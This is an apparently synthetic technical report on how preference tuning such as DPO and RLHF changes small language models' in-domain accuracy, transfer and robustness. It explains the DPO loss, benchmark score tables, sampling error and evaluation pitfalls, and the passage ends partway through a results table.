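# In-domain accuracy and robustness after preference tuning of small language models

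## Preference tuning, and what in-domain, transfer and robustness tests measure

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Developers use it mostly to make chat assistants more helpful and less harmful. Tuning on pairs of correct and wrong answers can also raise a model's accuracy on exam-style questions, but its other effects are less clear. A small language model, meaning one with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), might get better at the kind of question it trained on but worse at other kinds, or it might start to fail when somebody rewords the question. Model size, algorithm, learning rate and preference data could all change the result. Researchers also use several key terms, especially "robustness", in more than one sense, so this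 section explains the procedure and defines the terms before the report turns to the evidence.

### From a pretrained model to a preference-tuned one

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but often fails to do what a user wants. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers they have collected. Preference tuning generally follows SFT and adds rejected answers, which give the model examples of what not to write.

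The best-known early version of this sequence is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models by tuning GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The team used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations for SFT. Contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to move the language model towards answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

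RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons to turn rankings into scores. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The reinforcement learning stage then maximises the expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, beta (β), multiplied by the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, a frozen earlier copy that is normally the SFT model. Without the penalty, the model could drift into kinds of text on which the reward model is inaccurate, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

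### The DPO loss

Most experiments on small models use a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can reach the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their argument has three steps. For any reward function r, the model that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has a known form: it gives each answer y the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the model, as r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the preference pairs:

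L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Training minimises the average of L over all pairs. The prompt is x, the preferred ("winning") answer is y_w and the rejected ("losing") answer is y_l. π_θ(y | x) is the probability of answer y given prompt x under the model being trained, which has weights θ, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model. The logarithms are natural.

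For example, a preference pair might set B, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, against C, a wrong answer. In this example, the reference model gives B a probability of 0.20 and C a probability of 0.40. The tuned model starts out identical to the reference model, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the tuned model gives B 0.30 and C 0.20. The ratio for B is then 1.5 (logarithm 0.405) and the ratio for C is 0.5 (logarithm −0.693). The logarithms differ by 1.099, so the loss is −log σ(0.110) = 0.640 with β = 0.1 and −log σ(0.549) = 0.456 with β = 0.5.

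Beta therefore determines how far the model has to move from the reference model before a pair has little effect on training. To bring σ up to 0.9 on this pair, the odds of B against C have to grow 81-fold relative to the reference model when β = 0.5, and about 3.5 billion-fold when β = 0.1. A low beta thus lets the model move further, because each pair keeps affecting the updates even after the model ranks it correctly. The gradient of the loss also shows this. As Rafailov and colleagues point out, each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how wrongly the model currently orders the pair. In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.47 with β = 0.1, or to 0.37 with β = 0.5.

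The loss depends on how the answers' probabilities change relative to the reference model, so it can fall while the model still gets the question wrong. If B rises only to 0.24 and C falls only to 0.36, the DPO reward already orders the pair correctly, although C remains the likelier answer. Because only the relative movement of the two answers counts, the loss would also be 0.640 if B fell to 0.10 and C to 0.067. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

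### Other algorithms, and LoRA

Unlike DPO, RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a separate reward model and scores new answers that the language model writes during training. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this requires four models in memory at once, while DPO requires two. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also learns from scored new answers, but it samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. It therefore doesn't need the "critic", an extra network that PPO uses to estimate the score an answer is expected to get.

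The remaining algorithms stay closer to DPO:

- KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs no pairs, only single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable.
- ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) drops the reference model and folds SFT and preference tuning into one stage, by adding a term for the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to the ordinary SFT loss.
- SimPO (simple preference optimisation) also drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token so that length counts for less, and demands a fixed margin between the two answers.
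- IPO (identity preference optimisation) replaces the logistic function with a squared error around a fixed target, so that pushing a pair further apart than the target raises the loss again.
- DPOP (DPO-positive) adds a penalty to the DPO loss whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

Any of these algorithms can update all of a model's weights or train only a small addition to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does the latter. It freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million weights, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. In the following sections, a configuration is a combination of model, size, starting checkpoint, algorithm, learning rate, beta, preference data and choice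 of adapter.

### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the source of the pairs

The most common test of general knowledge in this literature is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so guessing yields 25%. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with about 12,000 questions and up to ten options each, which lowers the guessing rate to about 10%.

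Whether a benchmark is an in-domain test depends on where the preference pairs came from. An in-domain test uses held-out questions from the same source as the pairs. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, use MMLU-Pro for both in-domain and transfer tests. For the in-domain test, they turned MMLU-Pro into preference data, with the correct option as the preferred answer and an incorrect option as the rejected one, then trained on 80% of it and tested on the other 20%. For the transfer test, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro. UltraFeedback is a collection of about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from several language models, which GPT-4 rated for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. These ratings don't identify the correct option in an exam question on a subject such as chemistry.

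Many papers tune a model on chat data and then report its MMLU score, which makes it easy to confuse transfer with in-domain accuracy. A rise or fall in that score measures transfer, and does not show how the score would have changed if the model had been trained on MMLU-type pairs.

Transfer tests also differ in how far they are from the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, moved models from engineering questions on the forum site Reddit to cooking questions on the same site, which changes the subject but not the format. They also made a larger shift, from summaries of informal Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, which changes both style and subject. For exam questions, a shift comparable to the smaller one would be tuning on MMLU's biology questions and testing on its law questions.

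A robustness test keeps the subject the same but rewords the question, reorders the options, changes the layout, or adds a misleading cue, such as a user who suggests the wrong option. These changes should make no difference to the answer, but they can have large effects. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured how adding a long prompt that set the model up as a polite assistant changed scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered accuracy slightly, while formatting details of the test changed the score much more.

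The definition of accuracy also varies. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer above the wrong one, and chance is 50%. Generated-answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the model writes a correct answer. Gopalan and colleagues report both, and the two can differ widely on a ten-option test. For example, if a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20, one wrong option 0.30, and the other eight 0.0625 each, it ranks the correct option above eight of the nine wrong ones. Its pairwise accuracy on that question is 89%, but its most likely answer is wrong. A gain in pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model answers more questions correctly, and subtracting one kind of accuracy from the other makes little sense.

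### What counts as a trade-off

The in-domain change is the tuned model's score on the in-domain test minus the same model's score before preference tuning. The transfer or robustness change is the same difference on a transfer or robustness test. Each change can be positive or negative, so there are four possible combinations. In the table, the illustrative model scores 40% on both tests before tuning.

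| In-domain change | Change on the transfer or robustness test | Example scores after tuning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Gain | 55% and 52% | Tuning helped generally |
| Gain | Loss | 55% and 37% | Trade-off |
| Loss | Gain | 38% and 43% | Tuning missed its own target |
| Loss | Loss | 35% and 33% | General damage |

A trade-off is a gain on the in-domain test and a loss on the other test in the same tuned model. If the illustrative model went to 55% in-domain and 43% elsewhere, that would be weak transfer. Most of the gain would be in-domain, but the model would be no worse on other questions. Weak transfer is disappointing, but a trade-off is a reason not to tune the model, or to tune it differently.

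Requiring all the scores to come from a single model rules out a good deal of evidence that looks relevant. In the experiment by Gopalan and colleagues, the in-domain scores come from models trained on MMLU-Pro pairs, and the transfer scores come from other models trained on UltraFeedback. Comparing them is a fair way to learn which data help more on MMLU-Pro, but it can't show whether the models that improved on MMLU-Pro got worse on other tests.

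Karouzos and colleagues report a "generalization gap", the score in the source domain minus the score in the target domain, which doesn't show how much tuning changed either score. For summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B already has a gap of 29 points before any tuning, because one task is harder for it. A judging model preferred its summary to the human reference 45% of the time on Reddit posts and 16% of the time on news. After tuning, such a gap can widen even if both scores rise. This can also happen in robustness tests. If a model's score rises from 40% to 55% on the original questions and from 35% to 42% on reworded ones, the model has become more sensitive to wording even though it has improved on both tests.

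The cleanest baseline for measuring the effect of preference tuning is the model immediately before it, which for DPO is usually the reference model. Many papers compare with the pretrained model instead, so the change they measure combines the effects of SFT and preference tuning. With ORPO, the two effects cannot be distinguished because there is no separate SFT stage.

Small changes in accuracy may be noise. A 20% hold-out from MMLU-Pro contains about 2,400 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point. For a single subject with 100 questions, the standard error is five points. A paired comparison, which uses the same questions before and after tuning, is more precise than these figures suggest. Even so, a half-point loss in one training run, not repeated with another random seed, is weak evidence for recording a decline in the table.

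### Two meanings of robustness

So far, robustness has meant that answers stay correct at test time when the question changes in ways that should not matter. In papers on DPO, it very often means that training still works when some of the preference pairs have the wrong label. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats such noise as a data quality problem, and there are noise-robust variants of DPO designed to handle it.

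The DPO loss shows why mislabelled pairs are a concern. If the labels in the example pair above were reversed, training would push the probability of the wrong answer C up and that of B down. The loss also gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model's ordering contradicts the label, so the mislabelled pairs that a model would otherwise order correctly have the most influence. A method that copes with mislabelled pairs may well give a better model. But experimenters usually establish that a method copes by corrupting some of the training labels and then testing on clean questions, without rewording them or shuffling their options. Success with noisy labels is therefore not evidence of robustness at test time, though the two could occur together. Xiao and colleagues write in a single sentence that DPO is highly sensitive to noisy data and performs poorly on prompts unlike those in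 training, but these are separate claims that need separate experiments.

Robustness is used in other senses less often. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran what they called robustness experiments. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned the language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged, a sign of overfitting to the reward model used for tuning. Liu and colleagues describe a DPO variant that minimises the loss for the worst-off group of annotators. It is also called GRPO but is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation. From here on, unqualified "robustness" means robustness at test time.

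### Where the "alignment tax" comes from

The worry that preference tuning damages other abilities is older than DPO, and first appeared in the language model literature as the "alignment tax". Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used the term in December 2021 for the concern that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones. They tested the assistant prompt mentioned above, which contains 14 invented conversations and is some 4,600 words long, and "context distillation", which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were present. They were not yet tuning on preferences. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, performance fell slightly, and the drop did not depend strongly on model size.

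Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to RLHF in March 2022. Their tuned models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the commonsense test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. They called this a tax partly because people have an incentive to use unaligned models if alignment makes a model less capable. When they raised beta, scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. Mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked better. It raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation stayed below GPT-3's.

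A month later Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that the effect of preference tuning depended on model size. They tuned models on human preferences about helpful and harmless conversation and averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA. When the prompt contained no worked examples, small models lost accuracy, which the team called a severe tax, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same as before tuning. The team warned that work on small models alone could mislead anyone who extrapolates it to large ones. Extrapolating from large models to small ones could also mislead. Their main conclusion, that alignment training does essentially no harm to performance, was about large models and can't be assumed to hold for a model with 3 billion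 parameters.

All of these benchmarks were transfer tests, as defined above. The RLHF models had learned from preferences about chat and instructions, and they gained approval from human raters rather than accuracy on held-out questions from the source of their training pairs. An alignment tax is therefore evidence that preference tuning can lower transfer performance, but it doesn't show whether a model that gains in-domain accuracy has the same loss.

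Later authors used the term more loosely. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that the tax increased as the reward rose during training. Xiao and colleagues extend the term to conflicts between goals such as helpfulness and safety, and to models that become overconfident. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), which studies a method for adjusting the strength of alignment, shows that the result can depend heavily on the benchmark. For Qwen2.5-7B, raising alignment strength from zero to the stronger setting cut accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K from 82.2% to 65.5% and on MMLU from 71.4% to 69.3%, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 56.4% to 61.1%. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.3 points on GSM8K, and its MMLU score barely changed.

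The tax can also understate the damage to small models, because a model that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) defines the tax as accuracy before post-training minus accuracy after, so a positive number means a loss, the reverse of the convention used here. For TinyAya, a model of 3.35 billion parameters, the tax was 4.4 points in the languages with the most resources and 0.3 points in those with the fewest. The loss was smaller in the latter because accuracy was already close to the 50% that guessing gives, not because the model was more robust there. The study's main measure therefore divides the loss by the base model's margin above chance. The same correction is important for a small model that scores 13% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, because its score can fall only about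 three points before reaching chance, however much damage the tuning did.

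## Benchmark scores before and after preference tuning

Studies of how preference tuning affects a small model most often compare its scores on standard benchmarks before and after tuning. The model is tuned on general preference data, mostly chat, so the comparison measures transfer from that data to the benchmark tasks. Many of the changes are smaller than one percentage point, and some calculation is needed to tell which are meaningful.

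### A model with 1.5 billion parameters

In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery*, Podolskiy, Molokov and colleagues (2025) published scores after SFT and after DPO for Gamayun, a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters and an emphasis on Russian. Their preference data came mainly from the mixture released with Tulu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. They also used some of the SFT model's own answers, about 5%, as rejected answers.

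After preference tuning, scores rose on ten of the 13 benchmarks, fell on two and did not change on one. MMLU rose slightly, from 46.2% to 46.4%, while MMLU-Pro rose from 23.8% to 24.9% and GSM8K from 54.9% to 56.4%. The only large change was on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Its score rose from 40.7% to 56.2%. Both declines were in Russian. Belebele, a reading comprehension test, fell from 64.0% to 63.1%, and XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, fell from 48.4% to 47.8%. The Russian version of MMLU stayed at 41.2%.

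A round of DPO on general preferences did not undo the effect of Gamayun's earlier training on MMLU-type questions. The SFT data, used just before DPO, included about 380,000 synthetic multiple-choice questions, which the team wrote because small models struggle with that format. Nearly all of the MMLU gain after pretraining came from SFT, which raised the score from 43.9% to 46.2%.

The Gamayun team used fairly gentle DPO settings, with one pass through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They used a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. For a 200-token answer, their beta of 5 therefore constrains the model about as much as a beta of 0.025 in the ordinary loss, compared with the 0.01 that other teams use.

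Podolskiy and colleagues also compare the pretrained and final versions of five other models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. MMLU rose from 31.2% to 45.6% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 23.0% to 39.8% for Gemma-3-1B. It fell by 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.9 for SmolLM2 and 1.4 for OLMo 2. These changes reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, so the effect of preference tuning can't be isolated as it can for Gamayun, which has a separate score after SFT.

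### Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B

Several teams that propose new versions of DPO have scored models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the same way. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MixDPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs with a clear difference in quality and the SFT loss to the rest. For comparison, the team also scored ordinary DPO models that other researchers had released and the SFT models those started from. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that gives less weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly, and also reports scores for ordinary DPO. All these models were trained on UltraFeedback or on new answers to its prompts.

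The table gives the score before DPO and the score after it, in per cent. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Model and source | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamayun 1.5B (Podolskiy and colleagues) | 46.2 → 46.4 | 54.9 → 56.4 | not reported | 47.6 → 49.3 | 41.4 → 42.5 |
| Llama-3-8B (Pang and colleagues) | 63.78 → 63.37 | 47.5 → 52.5 | 45.24 → 53.46 | 61.30 → 64.78 | 56.16 → 61.67 |
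| Mistral-7B (Pang and colleagues) | 59.77 → 57.57 | 38.5 → 30.5 | 42.86 → 53.14 | 61.91 → 64.34 | 54.95 → 57.19 |
| Mistral-7B (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | 59.7 → 57.4 | 38.8 → 31.8 | 43.0 → 53.1 | 62.1 → 64.4 | 54.9 → 58.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | 65.7 → 66.1 | 75.7 → 75.4 | 51.7 → 56.3 | 58.7 → 59.1 | 58.3 → 61.3 |

HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge scores rose in every row, and TruthfulQA scores rose wherever a team measured them. Changes on MMLU and GSM8K were less consistent. Mistral-7B lost more than two points on MMLU and seven or eight on GSM8K, while Llama-3-8B lost 0.4 points on MMLU and gained five on GSM8K. Liu, Yu and colleagues report a decline on both benchmarks after DPO and connect it with the alignment tax. Their Mistral-7B scores show this decline, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 0.4 points on MMLU. Meta had preference-tuned that model before releasing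 it, so its starting score already reflects one round of preference tuning.

TruthfulQA scores probably rose because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback partly for truthfulness. The preference pairs therefore reward something much closer to what TruthfulQA tests than to what school mathematics problems test.

An average over benchmarks can hide losses on individual ones. In the scores from Pang and colleagues, Mistral-7B's average over six benchmarks rose from 55.8% to 56.8% after DPO, because a ten-point gain on TruthfulQA outweighed losses on MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

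Other losses gave different results from the same Mistral starting model. FocalPO left MMLU almost unchanged at 59.6%, but GSM8K still fell from 38.8% to 33.0%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FocalPO raised MMLU slightly to 66.1% but lowered GSM8K by 3.1 points. A steady MMLU score therefore does not guarantee that mathematical performance is unharmed, and benchmarks also give conflicting results across DPO settings.

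### The sampling error of one score

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its designers could have asked, so a model's score would vary somewhat with a different sample. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model with 63% accuracy on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions, this is √(0.63 × 0.37/14,042), or about 0.41 percentage points.

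If the two models had answered separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √2 times as large as that of a single score, or 0.58 points. Llama-3-8B's fall of 0.41 points on MMLU is smaller than that. The next table applies the same calculation to several of the changes above.

| Score | Number of questions | Change in points | Standard error of the change, without pairing |
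|---|---|---|---|
| Gamayun, MMLU | 14,042 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gamayun, MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | +1.1 | 0.6 |
| Gamayun, Russian Belebele | 900 | −0.9 | 2.3 |
| Gamayun, IFEval | 541 | +15.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 14,042 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU (Pang and colleagues) | 14,042 | −2.2 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K (Pang and colleagues) | apparently 200 | −8.0 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K (Liu, Yu and colleagues) | 1,319 | −7.0 | 1.9 |

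A common rule of thumb is to take a change seriously once it exceeds two standard errors. Gamayun's gain on IFEval and Mistral-7B's loss on MMLU easily exceed that threshold. Gamayun's loss on Belebele is eight questions out of 900, which is far less than two standard errors.

The number of questions matters when comparing the two GSM8K rows. The scores from Pang and colleagues all end in .0 or .5, which suggests that they used a subset of 200 questions. An eight-point fall on 200 questions is only 1.7 standard errors, whereas a seven-point fall on the full test is 3.8. Another sign of noise is that the two papers obtained GSM8K scores of 35.5% and 31.5% for what appears to be the same released Mistral-7B model, tuned with SimPO.

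The more benchmarks a paper reports, the more likely it is that at least one score will change substantially by chance. If preference tuning had no effect on 13 independent benchmarks, the chance that at least one score moved by more than two standard errors would still be nearly one half. A single surprising fall in a long list is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, unless someone had a reason to expect a fall on that benchmark beforehand.

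### Comparing the same questions

The calculation above overstates the uncertainty in a before-and-after comparison, because both models answer the same questions. Most questions that are easy for one model are easy for the other, so much of the sampling variation cancels. The comparison depends on how many questions change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

On a benchmark of n questions, let a be the number that only the tuned model gets right and b the number that only the original model gets right. The change in accuracy is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is approximately √(a + b)/n. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect these formulas only through n.

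Llama-3-8B's fall from 63.78% to 63.37% is a net loss of about 58 of 14,042 questions. The papers don't report how many questions changed between right and wrong. If 6% did (842 questions), the model gained 392 and lost 450. The standard error would then be √842/14,042, or 0.21 points, and the fall would be about two standard errors. On this assumption, a change that looked like noise is borderline evidence of a real loss.

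The result depends heavily on the assumed share. If 12% of the questions had changed, the standard error would be 0.29 points and the fall would be only 1.4 standard errors. Two published percentages are therefore not enough for a paired comparison, which requires the models' answers to each question, or at least the two counts a and b. A researcher who has run both models already has this data and could report the counts with almost no extra work.

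Even a precisely measured difference can be too small to matter. A loss of 0.4 points is one extra wrong answer in about 240 questions, which few users would notice.

### Why one training run is not enough

A paired comparison tests whether two particular models differ, but it can't establish that the tuning recipe caused the difference, because a second run of the same recipe would produce a somewhat different model. For instance, a different random seed changes the order of the training pairs and therefore the sequence of updates.

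Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, measured how much chat-quality scores vary between training seeds. Their method, weighted preference optimisation, gives more weight to pairs whose answers the model would be likely to write. They trained each configuration with five different seeds and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judging model compares answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral-7B won an average of 18.6% of the comparisons after DPO, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between seeds, and 23.7% after WPO, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

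With a single run of each method, the standard deviation of the gap would be √(1.0² + 2.1²), or about 2.3 points, so the observed gap of 5.1 points would be only a little over two standard deviations. For averages of five runs, the standard error falls to about 1.0 points, and the gap is nearly five times that. On MT-bench, a set of 80 harder chat questions scored from 1 to 10, the spread could be larger relative to the gap. When Zhou and colleagues mixed the model's own answers into the preference data, DPO averaged 7.14 and WPO averaged 7.38, a difference smaller than DPO's standard deviation of 0.41.

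These are chat scores, and MMLU accuracy may well vary less from seed to seed, but even modest variation would matter when the changes are small. If the standard deviation between seeds on MMLU were 0.3 points, combining it with the paired error of 0.21 from the example above would give a total error of 0.37 points, and Llama-3-8B's fall would again be about one standard error. The fall could still be real, but finding out would take several training runs.

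The evidence for Mistral-7B's loss is much stronger, because two separately trained DPO models lost similar amounts on MMLU, 2.2 and 2.3 points. Pang and colleagues scored a model released by other researchers, while Liu, Yu and colleagues trained one with their own implementation. Both models started from the same SFT model and were tuned on UltraFeedback. Two runs are few, but an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain both losses.

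Published error bars may not account for variation between training runs. Pang and colleagues give standard errors for AlpacaEval 2, but the benchmark's software calculates these from variation between instructions. The scores on MMLU, GSM8K and the other downstream tests have no error bars.

### When a change of format looks like lost ability

A model can also lose points without losing knowledge if the scoring software fails to recognise its answer. Software scores multiple-choice questions in two main ways. It either compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D, or lets the model write an answer and extracts the chosen option with a small program called a parser.

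Scoring by answer letter requires the model to handle the lettered format, which is hard for small models. Podolskiy and colleagues scored several models on an Italian translation of MMLU, both in the usual lettered form and in cloze form, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts themselves. EuroLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the best cloze score of six models, 33.2%, but scored only 24.4% in the lettered form, about what guessing would give. Qwen3-1.7B had the second-lowest cloze score, 30.2%, but the best lettered score, 51.8%. These results compare different models rather than the same model before and after tuning, but they show how much the format can affect scores.

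This also casts doubt on the large MMLU gains that Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B made after pretraining. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute such gains to the models learning to handle multiple-choice questions during instruction tuning. A 1-billion-parameter model probably did not learn enough law, medicine and physics from instruction-following examples to raise its score by 14 points.

When a benchmark uses written answers, the score also depends on whether the parser can read them. Preference tuning on chat data tends to make answers longer and more conversational, but a strict parser may expect a fixed phrase or a single letter. The more the answers differ from that format, the more of them the parser will fail to read.

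As a hypothetical example, suppose the SFT and DPO models both answer 60% of the questions correctly, but a strict parser can't read 3% of the SFT model's answers and 13% of the DPO model's. If the unread answers are right as often as the others and the software counts them all as wrong, the SFT model scores 58.2% and the DPO model 52.2%. This apparent six-point drop is larger than any of the MMLU changes from DPO in the table above, even though the two models are equally accurate.

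Some of Mistral-7B's loss on GSM8K could have the same cause, since the software must extract a final number from written working. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Liu, Yu and colleagues report how many answers the parser failed to read. The worked examples in the prompt probably reduce such failures by showing the model the expected layout. On MMLU, the software usually compares the probabilities of the answer letters. If it did so here, there was no text to parse, and the loss is harder to explain in this way.

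Format errors still matter to some users, because a program that expects a single letter breaks when the model writes three sentences. A clearer prompt or a better parser can fix these errors, whereas lost knowledge would require different training. A useful report would therefore give each model's accuracy under both a strict and a lenient parser, along with the share of its answers that could not be parsed.

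The evaluation set-up can change a tuned model's scores even when the model stays the same. Podolskiy and colleagues report two sets of scores on the Polish version of Belebele, one of them from a Polish leaderboard's software with a chat template, which puts conversation markers around each question. All six models scored lower in that set-up, by 0.2 to 5.6 points, and Gamayun lost 2.4. On Russian Belebele, the final Gamayun model appears to score 70.4% in the paper's main results, but it scores 63.1% in the comparison with SFT. The paper doesn't explain this seven-point gap, which is about eight times the loss that the comparison attributes to DPO.

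### Which scores get into the tables

Most of these papers present a new model or method, and their authors choose which benchmarks to report. Those choices need not reflect bad faith, since evaluation takes time and computing power, and a team that wants a more helpful chat model will naturally put most of its effort into chat tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that general benchmarks are somewhat unrelated to the goals of alignment, and report their results on them in an appendix.

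The choice of benchmarks can nevertheless make tuning look safer than it is. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) report in *DOG-DPO* that their method for selecting a small part of a large collection of safety preferences maintains general capabilities. Their "utility" score averages TruthfulQA with ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. But DPO raised TruthfulQA by 4.6 to 10.3 points in the four comparisons above that include it, even in the two where MMLU fell by more than two points. A utility score built on TruthfulQA could therefore rise while a model lost knowledge, so a separate knowledge test such as MMLU is needed.

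Gamayun's comparison with SFT has gaps of another kind. It leaves out two English commonsense tests and the tests in ten languages besides English and Russian, although the final model's main results include them. Without before-and-after scores, we can't tell whether preference tuning helped or harmed the model's Thai or Arabic, for example.

Researchers also choose which trained model to present. Podolskiy and colleagues settled on their DPO set-up after trying several datasets and settings, and Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reported the best result. If four runs are equally good and differ only by chance, the best will on average score about one standard deviation above their mean. Given the variation Zhou and colleagues found for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, that would add about a point to the win rate. Choosing the best run by average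 benchmark accuracy would also directly inflate the MMLU score, while choosing by chat quality wouldn't.

The largest gap in these papers is in-domain accuracy. The closest they come to measuring it is a set of chat scores for the same models. For the Mistral-7B model that lost 2.2 points on MMLU, Pang and colleagues report that the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 2.4% to 5.1%. AlpacaEval 2 resembles the model's training data more than MMLU does, so the results look very much like a trade-off. They don't show that in-domain accuracy rose, because the AlpacaEval instructions are not held-out UltraFeedback prompts and the win rate measures a judge's preferences rather than accuracy. Measuring an in-domain gain in accuracy requires preference pairs built from exam questions.

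## Experiments that tune on MMLU-type questions

Multiple-choice exam questions convert easily into preference pairs because each has one correct option and several wrong ones. Gopalan and colleagues made such pairs from MMLU-Pro and measured the in-domain gain for three small models. They tuned separate models on UltraFeedback to measure transfer. Two other projects built small models for medical and statistics exams. They found much smaller gains, but each tested at least one tuned model on more than one kind of question.

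### In-domain and transfer gains for three models

The three models were Qwen3-0.6B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. The 80/20 split of MMLU-Pro left about 9,600 questions for training and 2,400 for the in-domain test. The team split RewardBench 2 the same way. It is a set of about 1,870 prompts with good and bad answers, designed to test reward models on factuality, safety, mathematics and similar categories. The team also tested the models tuned on UltraFeedback on both test sets.

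In the main experiment, the team updated all the weights and made one pass through the data. They compared DPO with IPO, DPOP and their own variant, AuxDPO. AuxDPO adds variables to the loss because a real model usually can't represent the reward behind the preferences exactly. Their list of training settings omits beta and the learning rate.

The table gives the percentage change in pairwise accuracy relative to the untuned model.

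| Model | Test | DPO, in-domain | DPO, transfer | DPOP, in-domain | DPOP, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.12 | +11.34 | +56.67 | +17.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.58 | +6.25 | +44.21 | +4.16 |
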